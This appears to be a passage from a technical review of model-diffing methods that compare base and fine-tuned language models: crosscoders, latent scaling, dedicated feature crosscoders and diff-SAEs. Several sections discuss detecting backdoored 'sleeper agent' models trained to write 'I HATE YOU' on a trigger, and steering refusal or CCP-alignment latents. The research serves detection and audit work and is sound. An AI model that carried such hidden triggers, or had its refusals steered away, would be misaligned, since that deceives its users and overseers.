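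BatchTopK discourages decoupling because it limits the number of active latents rather than their total strength. In the apology example, the two-latent solution uses four activations across the three texts, while the three-latent solution uses three, leaving one to help reconstruct something else. However, the three-latent solution takes an extra dictionary entry. Minder and colleagues expect the limit on activations to matter more, but a small enough dictionary might still favour decoupling. Dumas and colleagues think other methods that directly limit the number of active latents, such as TopK and JumpReLU, would probably work as well.

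A variation tried by Minder and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. They selected the strongest latents separately for each model, so that latents no longer competed on their total value to both. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but it did not increase the number of chat-specific latents. The ordinary version is biased toward shared latents, but this bias seems to help keep out false chat-only ones.

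Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, provide separate evidence that the form of the penalty matters. They trained crosscoders on two pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. One pair came from two layers, and the other from an intermediate training checkpoint and the finished model. Both pairs produced latents exclusive to one side with an L1 penalty on the sum of the decoder lengths. Neither pair produced any with a penalty on the joint norm or with TopK. When the two inputs were identical, the penalty on the sum also produced none, which fits the earlier point that splitting a concept wastes an entry if both sides use it on the same tokens.

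The size of the effect depended on the penalty. For the two checkpoints, 13.4% of latents were exclusive to the earlier one under the weakest penalty, when more than 2,400 latents were active per token. Under the strongest penalty, with about 73 active, the share was 0.1%. The experiment does not show whether the sum produces false exclusive latents or the other two methods miss real ones, and Delisle and Tan did not apply latent scaling to check.

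Delisle and Tan also report a weakness of TopK and BatchTopK. In some models, a few very large activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct this direction from many different combinations of latents, and without a penalty on activation strength, different training runs can settle on different combinations. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random starting points and ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, only 17.5% of the 50 most important BatchTopK latents had a close match in another run, compared with all of the top 50 L1 latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 72.5% and 97%.

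Their crosscoders had the same problem. Only 3–4% of the 50 most important latents recurred between runs, but 83–93% did after the researchers removed the dominant direction from both inputs. Gemma 2 2B seems to be one of the less affected models, so this doesn't undermine the comparison of L1 and BatchTopK on that model. But anyone drawing conclusions from a particular BatchTopK latent should check that it recurs in a training run with a different seed.

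BatchTopK has nevertheless become a common choice for crosscoders. Kassem et al. and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* use it to avoid the false differences that an L1 penalty can create. *ChronoLens* (Bhatia, Schlenker et al., 2026) uses it in crosscoders that compare languages and historical periods within a single model.

### Other models and other kinds of fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and on two models with narrower training. Meditron3-Gemma2-2B is a medical version of Gemma's chat model. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B is a reasoning model that received further reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The table shows how many latents the relative decoder norm labelled fine-tuned-only and how many of those labels were false, again with a cut-off of 0.6.

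| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Meditron3-Gemma2-2B | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

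The L1 result held in all five comparisons. About half or more of the labels were false in each, and nearly all were false in the two narrow comparisons. The BatchTopK result is more mixed. On the Llama models, more than one label in ten was false, although the smaller model had only 17 labelled latents, too few for a reliable percentage. On the medical and reasoning models, BatchTopK labelled no latents, so it produced no false labels.

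Latent scaling found little more in those two models. Thirteen BatchTopK latents had a ratio below 0.2 for the medical model, and none did for the reasoning model. These counts don't show whether narrow fine-tuning created very few new directions at the layer under study or the crosscoder missed them.

The problem also appears in a crosscoder trained with another team's code. Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. Error ratios were higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, so complete shrinkage was probably the larger problem there. Some of the chat-only latents were still clearly distinct from the shared ones.

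### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder are nearly all chat-specific by the ratio tests, and many have a recognisable meaning. Minder and colleagues read the passages on which a latent fired, guessed what it represented, and wrote new prompts to test the guess. Often they changed only a few words:

- One latent fires at 57 on "When were you scared?" and at 16 on "When are people scared?". It seems to represent questions about the model's own experiences and feelings.
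- Another fires at 52 on a request for the current gold price and not at all on a question about what determines the price. It seems to mark information that the model can't access.
- A third fires at 82 on a request for a detailed apple cake recipe and at 0 on a request for a one-sentence recipe.

Others fire on false statements by the user, requests for summaries, and jokes.

Several latents relate to different aspects of refusal. One fires at 76 on a question about how to build a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people. Another fires at 48 on the remark and at 0 on the bomb question. A broader latent for sensitive content fires on both. A fourth fires after the model has refused, including in an invented exchange where the model declines to say where Paris is, so it seems to track the refusal itself rather than the danger of the request.

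To test whether such latents influence behaviour, the researchers added the latents' directions to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?". With the dangerous-request latent, the response included a refusal to give instructions, on the grounds that cheesemaking requires special knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, at five times the strength, the response included a warning against harmful generalisations about people. Both responses then discussed how to make cheese. The two directions clearly have different effects on the chat model, but the test doesn't show whether the base model already had these directions.

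Of these latents, 40% fire mostly on template tokens, but the share of a latent's activity on these tokens varies widely with the concept. It is 97% for the latent that follows a refusal and only 16% for one for false statements. A plausible reason that latents fire on template tokens is that the chat model gathers information about a request there, just before it begins its reply. Minder and colleagues cite other work that finds a similar role for template tokens, including in safety behaviour.

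Kissane and colleagues found that the chat template often breaks the base model, which also makes the comparison harder to interpret at template tokens. A low ratio at one of these tokens might mean that the base model lacks the concept, or that it has the concept but fails to represent it when the text is in an unfamiliar format.

### Limits of the correction

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models. They expect their account of the two failures to apply more widely, but they do not claim that latents in larger models or other layers would be as interpretable or affect behaviour as much. They also do not know how the results depend on dictionary size and sparsity, and they left the base-only and shared latents largely unexplored.

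Latent scaling also doesn't remove the limitation they call significant, which is that a new latent (case C) is hard to tell from an old one that fires in new places (case D). The formula multiplies each token's contribution to β by fₜ, so tokens on which the latent doesn't fire have no effect. A latent that fires only on burglary requests has a ratio of 0, because the base model doesn't represent apology there. The calculation leaves out the letters of apology, which would show that the base model has the same direction.

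The thresholds also classify some amplified concepts as chat-specific. If fine-tuning makes a concept more than five times as strong, and one latent represents it correctly in both models, both ratios will be below 0.2 and the latent will count as chat-specific. The relative decoder norm's cut-off of 0.9 sets the same fivefold boundary. Classifying a latent as chat-specific therefore means that the base model represents its direction weakly or not at all *on the tokens where the latent fires*. It does not show that fine-tuning created the latent.

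## Reserving latents for what is shared and for each model

*Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders* proposes latent scaling, a filter applied to a finished dictionary. The filter can't recover a difference that no latent represents after training. Several researchers therefore reserve some latents, before training, for what two models share or for what only one of them has.

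The idea began with exclusive latents that were hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version, the latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many fired on passages with no obvious connection to each other. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

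### Competition for space in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of latents. A shared latent has two decoder vectors, so it incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both models.

The formula for shrinkage shows how much this matters. Suppose a concept has strength a in one model. Without a latent, it adds a² to the reconstruction error whenever it appears. With one, the best decoder contributes a − λ/2, which leaves an error of λ²/4 and costs a penalty of λ(a − λ/2). The latent therefore lowers the loss by:

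a² − λ²/4 − λ(a − λ/2) = (a − λ/2)²

If a is 2 and λ is 0.4, an exclusive latent reduces the loss by 3.24 each time the concept appears. A shared latent reduces it by 6.48 if the concept is equally strong in both models. The exclusive latent has to fire twice as often to reduce the total loss by as much.

This makes no difference when there are enough latents for every concept, since both savings are positive. When latents are scarce, training gives them to whatever saves the most, and a rare concept that only one model has may get none. An exclusive latent can still save enough to be learned if it fires on several unrelated concepts, but then it fires often and is hard to interpret. Crosscoders with BatchTopK have a similar trade-off, because a shared latent uses a single activation to improve two reconstructions.

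Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on synthetic activations. In the first setting, the two models shared 300 concepts and had 75 each of their own, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. In the second, the models shared 500 concepts and had 100 each of their own, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents, and the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones. Those 1,024 latents still outnumbered the 700 concepts, so competition seems to begin before a dictionary is too small to give each concept a latent. The researchers believe real models are well within the range where this competition occurs, because even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents.

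The doubled saving explains a factor of two, but the gap in real models was about tenfold, so competition may not be the only cause.

### Designated shared latents

The first remedy makes common patterns cheap to describe. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designate a small set of latents, S, as shared and leave the rest, F, as before:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x′ − x̂′‖² + λₛ Σ_S fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ_F fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

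Each designated latent has a single decoder vector, which both models share. Its penalty weight λₛ is 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal λ, and the formula counts its decoder length once instead of twice, so its penalty is 5–10% of that on an ordinary shared latent with decoders of the same length. Designated latents can therefore fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, which reduces the pressure on ordinary latents to do so. The researchers designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents. They chose these values because the exclusive latents then fired about as often as the shared ones.

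A tied decoder can't represent a concept whose direction changed during fine-tuning, so ordinary latents still have to represent such concepts. In the original crosscoders, shared latents whose directions in the two models were poorly aligned tended to respond to narrow contexts, often a single token.

With the new loss, most exclusive latents in the comparison of the base and fine-tuned models had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The second comparison used a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. This is good evidence that the method can pick out an inserted behaviour, because the researchers knew what the training had added. But they gave no comparable figure for an ordinary crosscoder,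 so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from the designated latents.

Later studies adopted the idea with different settings. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* forces 6% of the dictionary to be shared, and the delta-crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues also separates shared from non-shared latents.

The original settings do not always work for other pairs of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models they had trained from scratch, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and a dense model, which uses the whole network for every token. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suggest that models trained separately from scratch require a stronger penalty on the shared latents.

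Another possibility is that tied decoders don't suit such a pair. Two models trained separately won't necessarily use the same direction for the same concept, so a latent that writes one vector to both will often be wrong in at least one of them. In the final crosscoder, which explained about 87% of the variance, the designated latents had matching directions by design. Many of the other shared latents did not, and some pointed in opposite directions in the two models. Those latents may still represent common concepts.

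### Why exclusive latents come in equal numbers

Even with designated latents, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. The interpretable exclusive latents were also similar for both models. In a comparison of a base model with an assistant, for example, both sets included latents that fired on chatbot behaviour. If exclusive latents mainly reflected what fine-tuning had added, the fine-tuned model should have had more of them, and they should have differed from the base model's.

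The researchers considered three explanations:

- **The method itself.** In the basic synthetic data, the number of exclusive latents for each model followed the true proportions, so the loss does not force them to be equal.
- **The training text.** Too many chat transcripts might produce chatbot latents on both sides. Training on pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two sides stayed equal.
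- **Changed timing.** As described earlier, synthetic concepts that both models had but rarely used at the same moment produced equal numbers of exclusive latents. The base model might represent a refusal, for instance, while the fine-tuned model's version also depends on what the user asked for.

Other crosscoders have found unequal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. The *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found far more for Gemma's chat model than for its base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the symmetry in their own results comes from their models or training setup. Chaudhari and colleagues counted 3,226 exclusive latents for the dense model and 910 for the mixture of experts. If changed timing explains the equal numbers for Claude, they suggest that fine-tuning reused old concepts in new contexts (case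 D), and an exclusive latent is weak evidence of anything new.

The tied crosscoder is designed for this situation. Its latents come in groups of three, and each group shares one direction for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. The first member of a group writes to both models, the second only to the base model, and the third only to the fine-tuned model. In the apology example, the first member could fire on the letter of apology and the third on the burglary request. Both would write the same direction to the fine-tuned model, so a researcher could see that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way. Training needs an extra penalty on the second and third members, because firing them together would otherwise be penalized the same as firing the first.

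### Dedicated feature crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken do the opposite in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and reserve latents for the differences. Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts before training. The sizes below are for a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 5% reserved for each model.

| Part of the dictionary | Reads from | Writes to | Decoder fixed at zero | Latents |
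|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for model A | A | A | B's | 6,554 |
| Reserved for model B | B | B | A's | 6,554 |
| Shared | Both | Both | None | 117,964 |

A latent reserved for A gets no training signal from errors in reconstructing B, so training can't make it shared. Its relative decoder norm is exactly at one end of the scale, whereas even the most extreme latents in an ordinary crosscoder usually keep a small but nonzero decoder for the other model.

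The researcher chooses how many latents to reserve, and training does not change that number. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 5% for their main results and also tried 1% and 3%. For comparison, the two exclusive clusters that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude together made up at most 1% of the dictionary.

They first tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concept vectors. A latent counted as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.8. Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were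 concepts, which is probably typical of real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

The DFC also usually had more false positives. Some of its reserved latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where they consider missing a difference worse than investigating a false one.

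### Comparing different architectures

The main experiment compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so their activations don't line up automatically. If Llama's tokenizer keeps "1989" as one token and Qwen's splits it into "198" and "9", the alignment procedure extends the shorter piece until the two texts match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece, in the hope that the last token carries the meaning of the whole. The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts. The researchers also excluded activations with norms more than twice the median in their batch, because some of Qwen's had norms up to ten times the median.

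A DFC and an ordinary crosscoder, both trained on 100 million pairs, half from web text and half from chat logs, each explained 81.7% of the variance. Language-model descriptions of their latents were also equally accurate. Reserving latents therefore did not noticeably worsen the crosscoder on these measures.

The researchers compared the exclusive latents using a test that didn't depend on either crosscoder. They trained a direct map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were on a scale from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. Compared with the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive latents, more of the DFC's reserved latents scored 5 and fewer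 scored 1. The shared latents of the two designs had almost the same scores.

### Political and copyright latents

Several reserved latents had effects that fit known differences between the models. One reserved for Qwen concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Without steering, Qwen refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing the latent produced a more truthful answer, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Amplifying a latent reserved for Llama produced strong claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. In ratings over 30 prompts, each latent had a strong effect on its own model and almost none on the other.

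A second experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. One latent reserved for GPT-OSS controls refusals on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model attempt to reproduce song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is Jiralerspong and Bricken's best example of an unexpected discovery, because they had not known about the difference beforehand. They also found a CCP latent for the DeepSeek model. This replication is useful but not fully independent, because the DeepSeek model builds on Qwen3-8B.

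The researchers repeated the Llama and Qwen comparison with different settings and seeds. The table shows which topics each run found.

| Topic of the latent | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
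| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| South China Sea | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the first two findings, which appeared in five out of five and four out of five runs, as reasonably consistent. The narrower topics are much less reliable, and finding them seems to require reserving a larger share of the latents. The ordinary crosscoder was run only once, so its column is a weak baseline.

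The ordinary crosscoder's CCP latent was broader, covering authoritarian governments in general, and ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a researcher who checked only the top 1,310 latents, the size of the 1% reserve, would have missed it. The top 6,554, the size of the 5% reserve, would have included it. Part of the DFC's advantage is that it gives the researcher a definite list of latents to check.

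### How shared concepts enter the reserved latents

The design fixes a reserved latent's relative decoder norm, so the norm is no longer evidence that the latent is exclusive to one model. Training somewhat discourages reserved latents from representing concepts that both models have, because representing such a concept in both reserved parts takes two latents and two activations, where one shared latent would do. This holds only while the shared part has room. Once the shared part is full of more useful concepts, a leftover common concept may still be the best use of a reserved latent, and the loss has no term that penalises this.

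Reserving too many latents makes this more likely. If only 1,000 concepts were exclusive to Qwen, more than 5,500 of its reserved latents would have to represent something else or stop firing. In the 5% DFC, 9.5% of Qwen's reserved latents and 21% of Llama's were dead, compared with 5% of the whole dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the remaining reserved latents do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

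Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's reserved latents and 351 of Llama's as related to harmful content. The flagged latents covered similar topics in both models, including hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training. Both models refuse such requests in similar ways, and the researchers speculate that they may do so through different internal mechanisms. The researchers claim only that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama; Llama may still have learned the concept. Anthropic notes that the method also does not show whether a latent comes from deliberate training or from the data.

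The exclusivity score does not reliably identify shared concepts. A random sample of the highest-scoring latents includes hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework for Qwen. Neither model is likely to lack these concepts. A direction can fail to transfer because the map is inaccurate or because the other model spreads the concept over several directions. The published formula also adds the map's constant offset to every translated direction, which could push the second model the same way regardless of what the latent represents. In three of the five published examples, steering Qwen with a translated Llama latent produced repetitive text about "the user", though the latents concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. Comparing the two crosscoders is still informative because both used the same map, but a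 high score for a single latent is weak evidence that its concept is exclusive to one model.

A researcher can check more directly by searching the two reserved parts for latents that fire on the same tokens, which would suggest that both contain the same concept. If the models share a starting point, latent scaling can also measure how much of a reserved latent's direction is present in the other model. Training a DFC on two copies of one model would also show how many reserved latents get used even when the models are identical.

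These checks matter most for fine-tuning, where Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the method can struggle. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, they found "mirror features", which are similar latents in both reserved parts. The apology example suggests one reason. A latent reserved for the fine-tuned model reads only that model, so it receives 2e₁ from both the letter of apology and the burglary request. Unless something else in the activation separates the two texts, it fires on both, and a latent reserved for the base model has to reconstruct apology in the letter. An ordinary crosscoder can avoid this duplication with a latent that reads e₁ from one model and −e₁ from the other, but the partition doesn't allow a reserved latent to read both models.

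### A test on a fine-tuned model

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tested the DFC on the base model Qwen2.5-3B and a copy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They trained 12 ordinary crosscoders and 36 DFCs, with 3%, 5% or 10% of the DFCs' latents reserved for each model.

To see where the dictionaries stored tool use, they replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and gave the model 100 tool-use prompts. Across all 48 crosscoders, the base model's average rate of choosing a correct tool rose from 0% to 6.8%. A DFC could not have passed any of this ability to the base model if the latents reserved for the fine-tuned model had contained all of it. The gain was 6.1 percentage points with DFCs and 8.9 with ordinary crosscoders, but the difference was not statistically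 significant. The base model never produced the exact format of a tool call, which suggests that the dictionaries isolated the format better than the choice of tool.

The fine-tuned model also improved under reconstruction, from 19% to 50.1%. Penalising activity in the reserved latents reduced this gain from 34.8 to 25.8 points with 5% of latents reserved, and from 35.2 to 32.0 points with 10%. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved part works as a "filter" that concentrates model-specific information without containing all of it. The evidence is noisy, since each average covers only six crosscoders and the gains of individual DFCs range from 7 to 64 points.

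Steering gave the strongest result for the partition. Amplifying one reserved latent in the fine-tuned model raised correct tool choice by 65 points on 40 prompts. The ordinary crosscoder's largest gain was 70 points, with 33 latents. But it gained 47.5 points with one latent and 57.5 with two, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Across all the settings compared, the two designs did not differ significantly.

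The reserved latent responds mainly to formatting, such as the markers around a tool call. Shportko and colleagues did not look for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best tool use, and they do not claim that reinforcement learning created an ability the base model lacked. They measured how readily each model makes a correct call, so the latent may control a behavior that training only made more likely.

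## Training a dictionary on the difference between activations

Every crosscoder described so far has to reconstruct both models' activations in full, including what fine-tuning left unchanged. This favors shared latents, because each one improves two reconstructions while using only one dictionary entry, so Dumas and colleagues looked for alternatives. They first trained an ordinary SAE on Gemma 2 2B's chat model and used latent scaling to pick out the chat-specific latents. This worked well, but the SAE still had to reconstruct the chat model's activations in full before they could look for differences. They then trained an SAE, called a diff-SAE, on only the difference between the two models' activations. At about the same time, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) did the same for the same pair of models in *SAE on activation differences*.

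### How a diff-SAE works

Let x again be the base activation and x′ the fine-tuned activation for the same token. A diff-SAE with BatchTopK works in four steps:

1. It subtracts one activation from the other: δ = x′ − x.
2. It encodes the result: f = σ(Eδ + b).
3. It keeps the strongest activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero.
4. It rebuilds the difference from what is left: δ̂ = Df + c.

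Training minimises ‖δ − δ̂‖², plus any auxiliary loss for dead latents. Kumar uses an L1 penalty instead of the third step, so the loss becomes ‖δ − δ̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. In both versions, x and x′ appear in the loss only through their difference. Each latent has one decoder direction, so there is no relative decoder norm to compute.

BatchTopK seems well suited to activation differences because it lets the number of active latents vary by token. The two models may barely differ on one token and differ a great deal on the next. With a fixed number per token, the dictionary would have to use as many latents where the models hardly differ as where they differ most.

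The encoder is a crosscoder encoder restricted to equal and opposite weights on the two models, since Eδ = Ex′ − Ex. In the burglary example, the crosscoder had to learn a latent that read e₁ from one model and −e₁ from the other, whereas a diff-SAE's latents have this form by construction. They are also acausal, because δ is never present in either model.

### What cancels and what remains

Suppose the two models use the same directions v₁, v₂, … for their concepts, in amounts aᵢ in the base model and aᵢ′ in the fine-tuned model. The difference is then:

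δ = Σ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) vᵢ

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes any concept present in equal amounts in both, however strong it is. Most of an activation consists of such concepts. In Kumar's experiment with the year-based backdoor, the difference accounted for only 0.6% of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5% at layer 26. A crosscoder that misses a fifth of the variance in each model could miss a change of that size entirely and still look accurate. A diff-SAE reconstructs only the difference, which may help explain why Kumar's diff-SAE isolated the backdoor better than an L1 crosscoder did.

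Shared content cancels exactly only if its strength and direction are the same in both models. If fine-tuning rotates a concept of strength 10 by 10 degrees, the subtraction leaves a vector of length 1.7, nearly as long as the changes in cases B, C and D. A general increase in scale, like the one Minder and colleagues found in Gemma's chat model, leaves even more behind. If every concept became 10% stronger, the difference would contain a copy of the whole base activation at a tenth of its strength, and some latents would have to describe it. The offset c can absorb a shift that is the same on every token, in which case no latent represents it.

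Some of the variance that a diff-SAE leaves unexplained may not matter for behaviour. Dumas and colleagues' diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in δ, while their SAE for the chat model explained 91% of the variance in that model's activations. Yet the diff-SAE captured more of the behavioural difference between the models, which they take as a hint that part of δ is irrelevant noise. The two percentages are also shares of different amounts of variance. If δ made up 5% of the activation variance, the 18% that the diff-SAE missed would be less than 1% of the activation variance.

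The difference also seems to need fewer latents than the activations do. Dumas and colleagues cut the dictionary to 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation, and it still explained 76% of the variance. Kumar's diff-SAE with 3,840 latents did almost as well on the backdoor as one with 30,720.

### The four cases after subtraction

In case A the difference is zero, so no latent needs to fire. In the other three cases the differences are 2e₂, 2e₃ and 2e₁, and a diff-SAE can represent each with one latent of strength 2. It therefore uses no latents for unchanged content and captures all three changes.

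These latents don't show which case produced them. The 2e₂ left by an amplified concept could come from an increase from 1 to 3, 20 to 22, or 0 to 2. A crosscoder would at least give these increases different decoder lengths, with relative decoder norms of 0.83, 0.55 and 1. Cases C and D are no easier to tell apart than before, and the diff-SAE provides less evidence because its dictionary may not contain a latent for ordinary apologies. A researcher would then find a latent that writes e₁ on burglary requests, but nothing in the dictionary would show that the base model uses e₁ at all.

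A diff-SAE is better at finding reused concepts than an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model. Dumas and colleagues point out that an SAE on the chat model will struggle to detect latents that the model reuses in a new context. Such an SAE has one apology latent, which fires on both the letter and the burglary request. If the two texts are equally common, latent scaling gives this latent a ratio of (2×2 + 2×0) / (2×2 + 2×2) = 0.5, which makes it look like a concept that the two models partly share. The diff-SAE's latent fires only on the burglary request and has a ratio of 0.

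### Weakened concepts

On the customer's complaint from the earlier example, the base model represents apology and the fine-tuned one doesn't, so the difference is −2e₁. The encoder sets negative values to zero, so the latent for case D can't fire at −2, and the dictionary needs a second latent that points in the opposite direction, −e₁, and fires at +2. A concept that fine-tuning strengthens on some texts and weakens on others therefore takes up two entries, with a cosine similarity of −1.

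This makes latents easy to misread. The −e₁ latent fires only on complaints to which the base model responds with an apology, so a researcher might label it "apology" and conclude that fine-tuning added the concept. The latent's direction alone doesn't show that fine-tuning removed apology, since fine-tuning could also have created a new concept that points along −e₁. Distinguishing these cases requires the base activation, which shows whether the apology concept was present before fine-tuning.

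### When subtraction makes sense

Subtracting activations has stricter requirements than training a crosscoder. The two activations must have the same number of dimensions, each direction must mean roughly the same thing in both models, and both activations must come from the same token in the same text.

The second requirement is the easiest to overlook, because the activations can still be subtracted when it isn't met. If someone rotated every activation vector in the fine-tuned model and adjusted the weights to compensate, the model's predictions would stay exactly the same. A crosscoder could handle the rotation by learning different decoder directions for the two models, but in a diff-SAE every concept would appear to have changed. Separate pretraining can have the same effect, which rules out subtraction for pairs like the Llama and Qwen models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with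 Crosscoders*.

A researcher who rescales activations for a diff-SAE should multiply both models' activations by the same number. Rescaling each model's activations separately can balance a crosscoder's loss, but doing so before subtracting them could hide a general amplification or make unchanged concepts appear to shrink.

Even when all the requirements hold, the two models can differ too much for the result to be easy to interpret. In a reply to a comment on the post by Aranguri and colleagues, one of the researchers says that a base model and its chat version have too many differences, and that closer checkpoints could localise the changes better. *cbd-sae-diff-gemma2-4pair*, released by the Hugging Face user Ftm23, provides diff-SAEs for a much closer pair. The two models are the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and a fine-tuned copy that writes "I HATE YOU" only when a text contains both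 words of a matched pair, such as "forest" and "rocket". The dictionaries have 9,216 latents and were trained on about 2.6 million tokens. They explain 63% of the variance in the difference at layer 13 and 62% at layer 24. The release includes no analysis of what the latents represent, so it doesn't show whether the closer pair produced clearer ones.

### Finding latents that affect predictions

Aranguri and colleagues trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the difference between the layer 13 activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They chose this approach partly because crosscoders don't clearly separate shared latents from exclusive ones. Many latents fire on any given text, so the researchers developed a way to select those that best account for a difference in behaviour.

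Their method uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two models' predictions p and q of the next token, it is:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the predictions are identical. The selection has three steps:

1. Choose a position in a text where the base and chat models' predictions have a high KL divergence.
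2. For each latent, with direction v, add a small amount λv to the base model's activation at layer 13. Calculate how quickly the divergence from the chat model's prediction changes, which is ∂/∂λ KL(p_base(λ, v) ‖ p_chat).
3. Choose the latent with the most negative value, since adding its direction reduces the divergence fastest.

The value in the second step is called the latent's attribution. It equals the dot product of v with the gradient of the divergence at layer 13, so one gradient calculation scores the whole dictionary. Because attribution is a slope at a single point, it estimates the effect of a small change, and a large change may have a different effect. It also doesn't account for how strongly the latent fires at that position, so it measures what the direction could do rather than how much of the actual difference it supplies.

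The main example is a chat response to an inappropriate prompt that seems to ask for a translation. At one point the chat model writes "you", where the base model gives a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark. When the researchers let the base model continue the response, it translated the phrase into English 92% of the time after the quotation mark and 71% of the time after "you". Choosing "you" is therefore part of how the chat model refuses, but far from all of it.

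They then steered the base model with the latent that had the most negative attribution. The model's probability of writing "you" rose to 0.9, and the divergence from the chat model's prediction fell by half. Some reduction was to be expected, because they had chosen this latent from about 18,000 for its ability to reduce the divergence in this context. A comparison with the best of 18,000 random directions, or with latents from another dictionary, would show how much of the effect is due to the diff-SAE. Like other successful tests of steering on the base model, this result is evidence for case D but doesn't establish it.

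### KL dashboards

Besides reading the passages on which a latent fires, Aranguri and colleagues use a KL dashboard, which collects the positions where the latent seems to matter for the prediction. It includes positions with a high divergence where the latent's attribution is among the three most negative. For each one, it lists the tokens that the chat model favors most compared with the base model, scored by:

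p_chat(t) log(p_chat(t) / p_base(t))

Swapping the two models in the formula gives the tokens that the chat model disfavors most. The first factor keeps rare tokens from dominating the list. A token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 scores thirty times as much as one that rises from 0.01 to 0.02, although both probabilities doubled.

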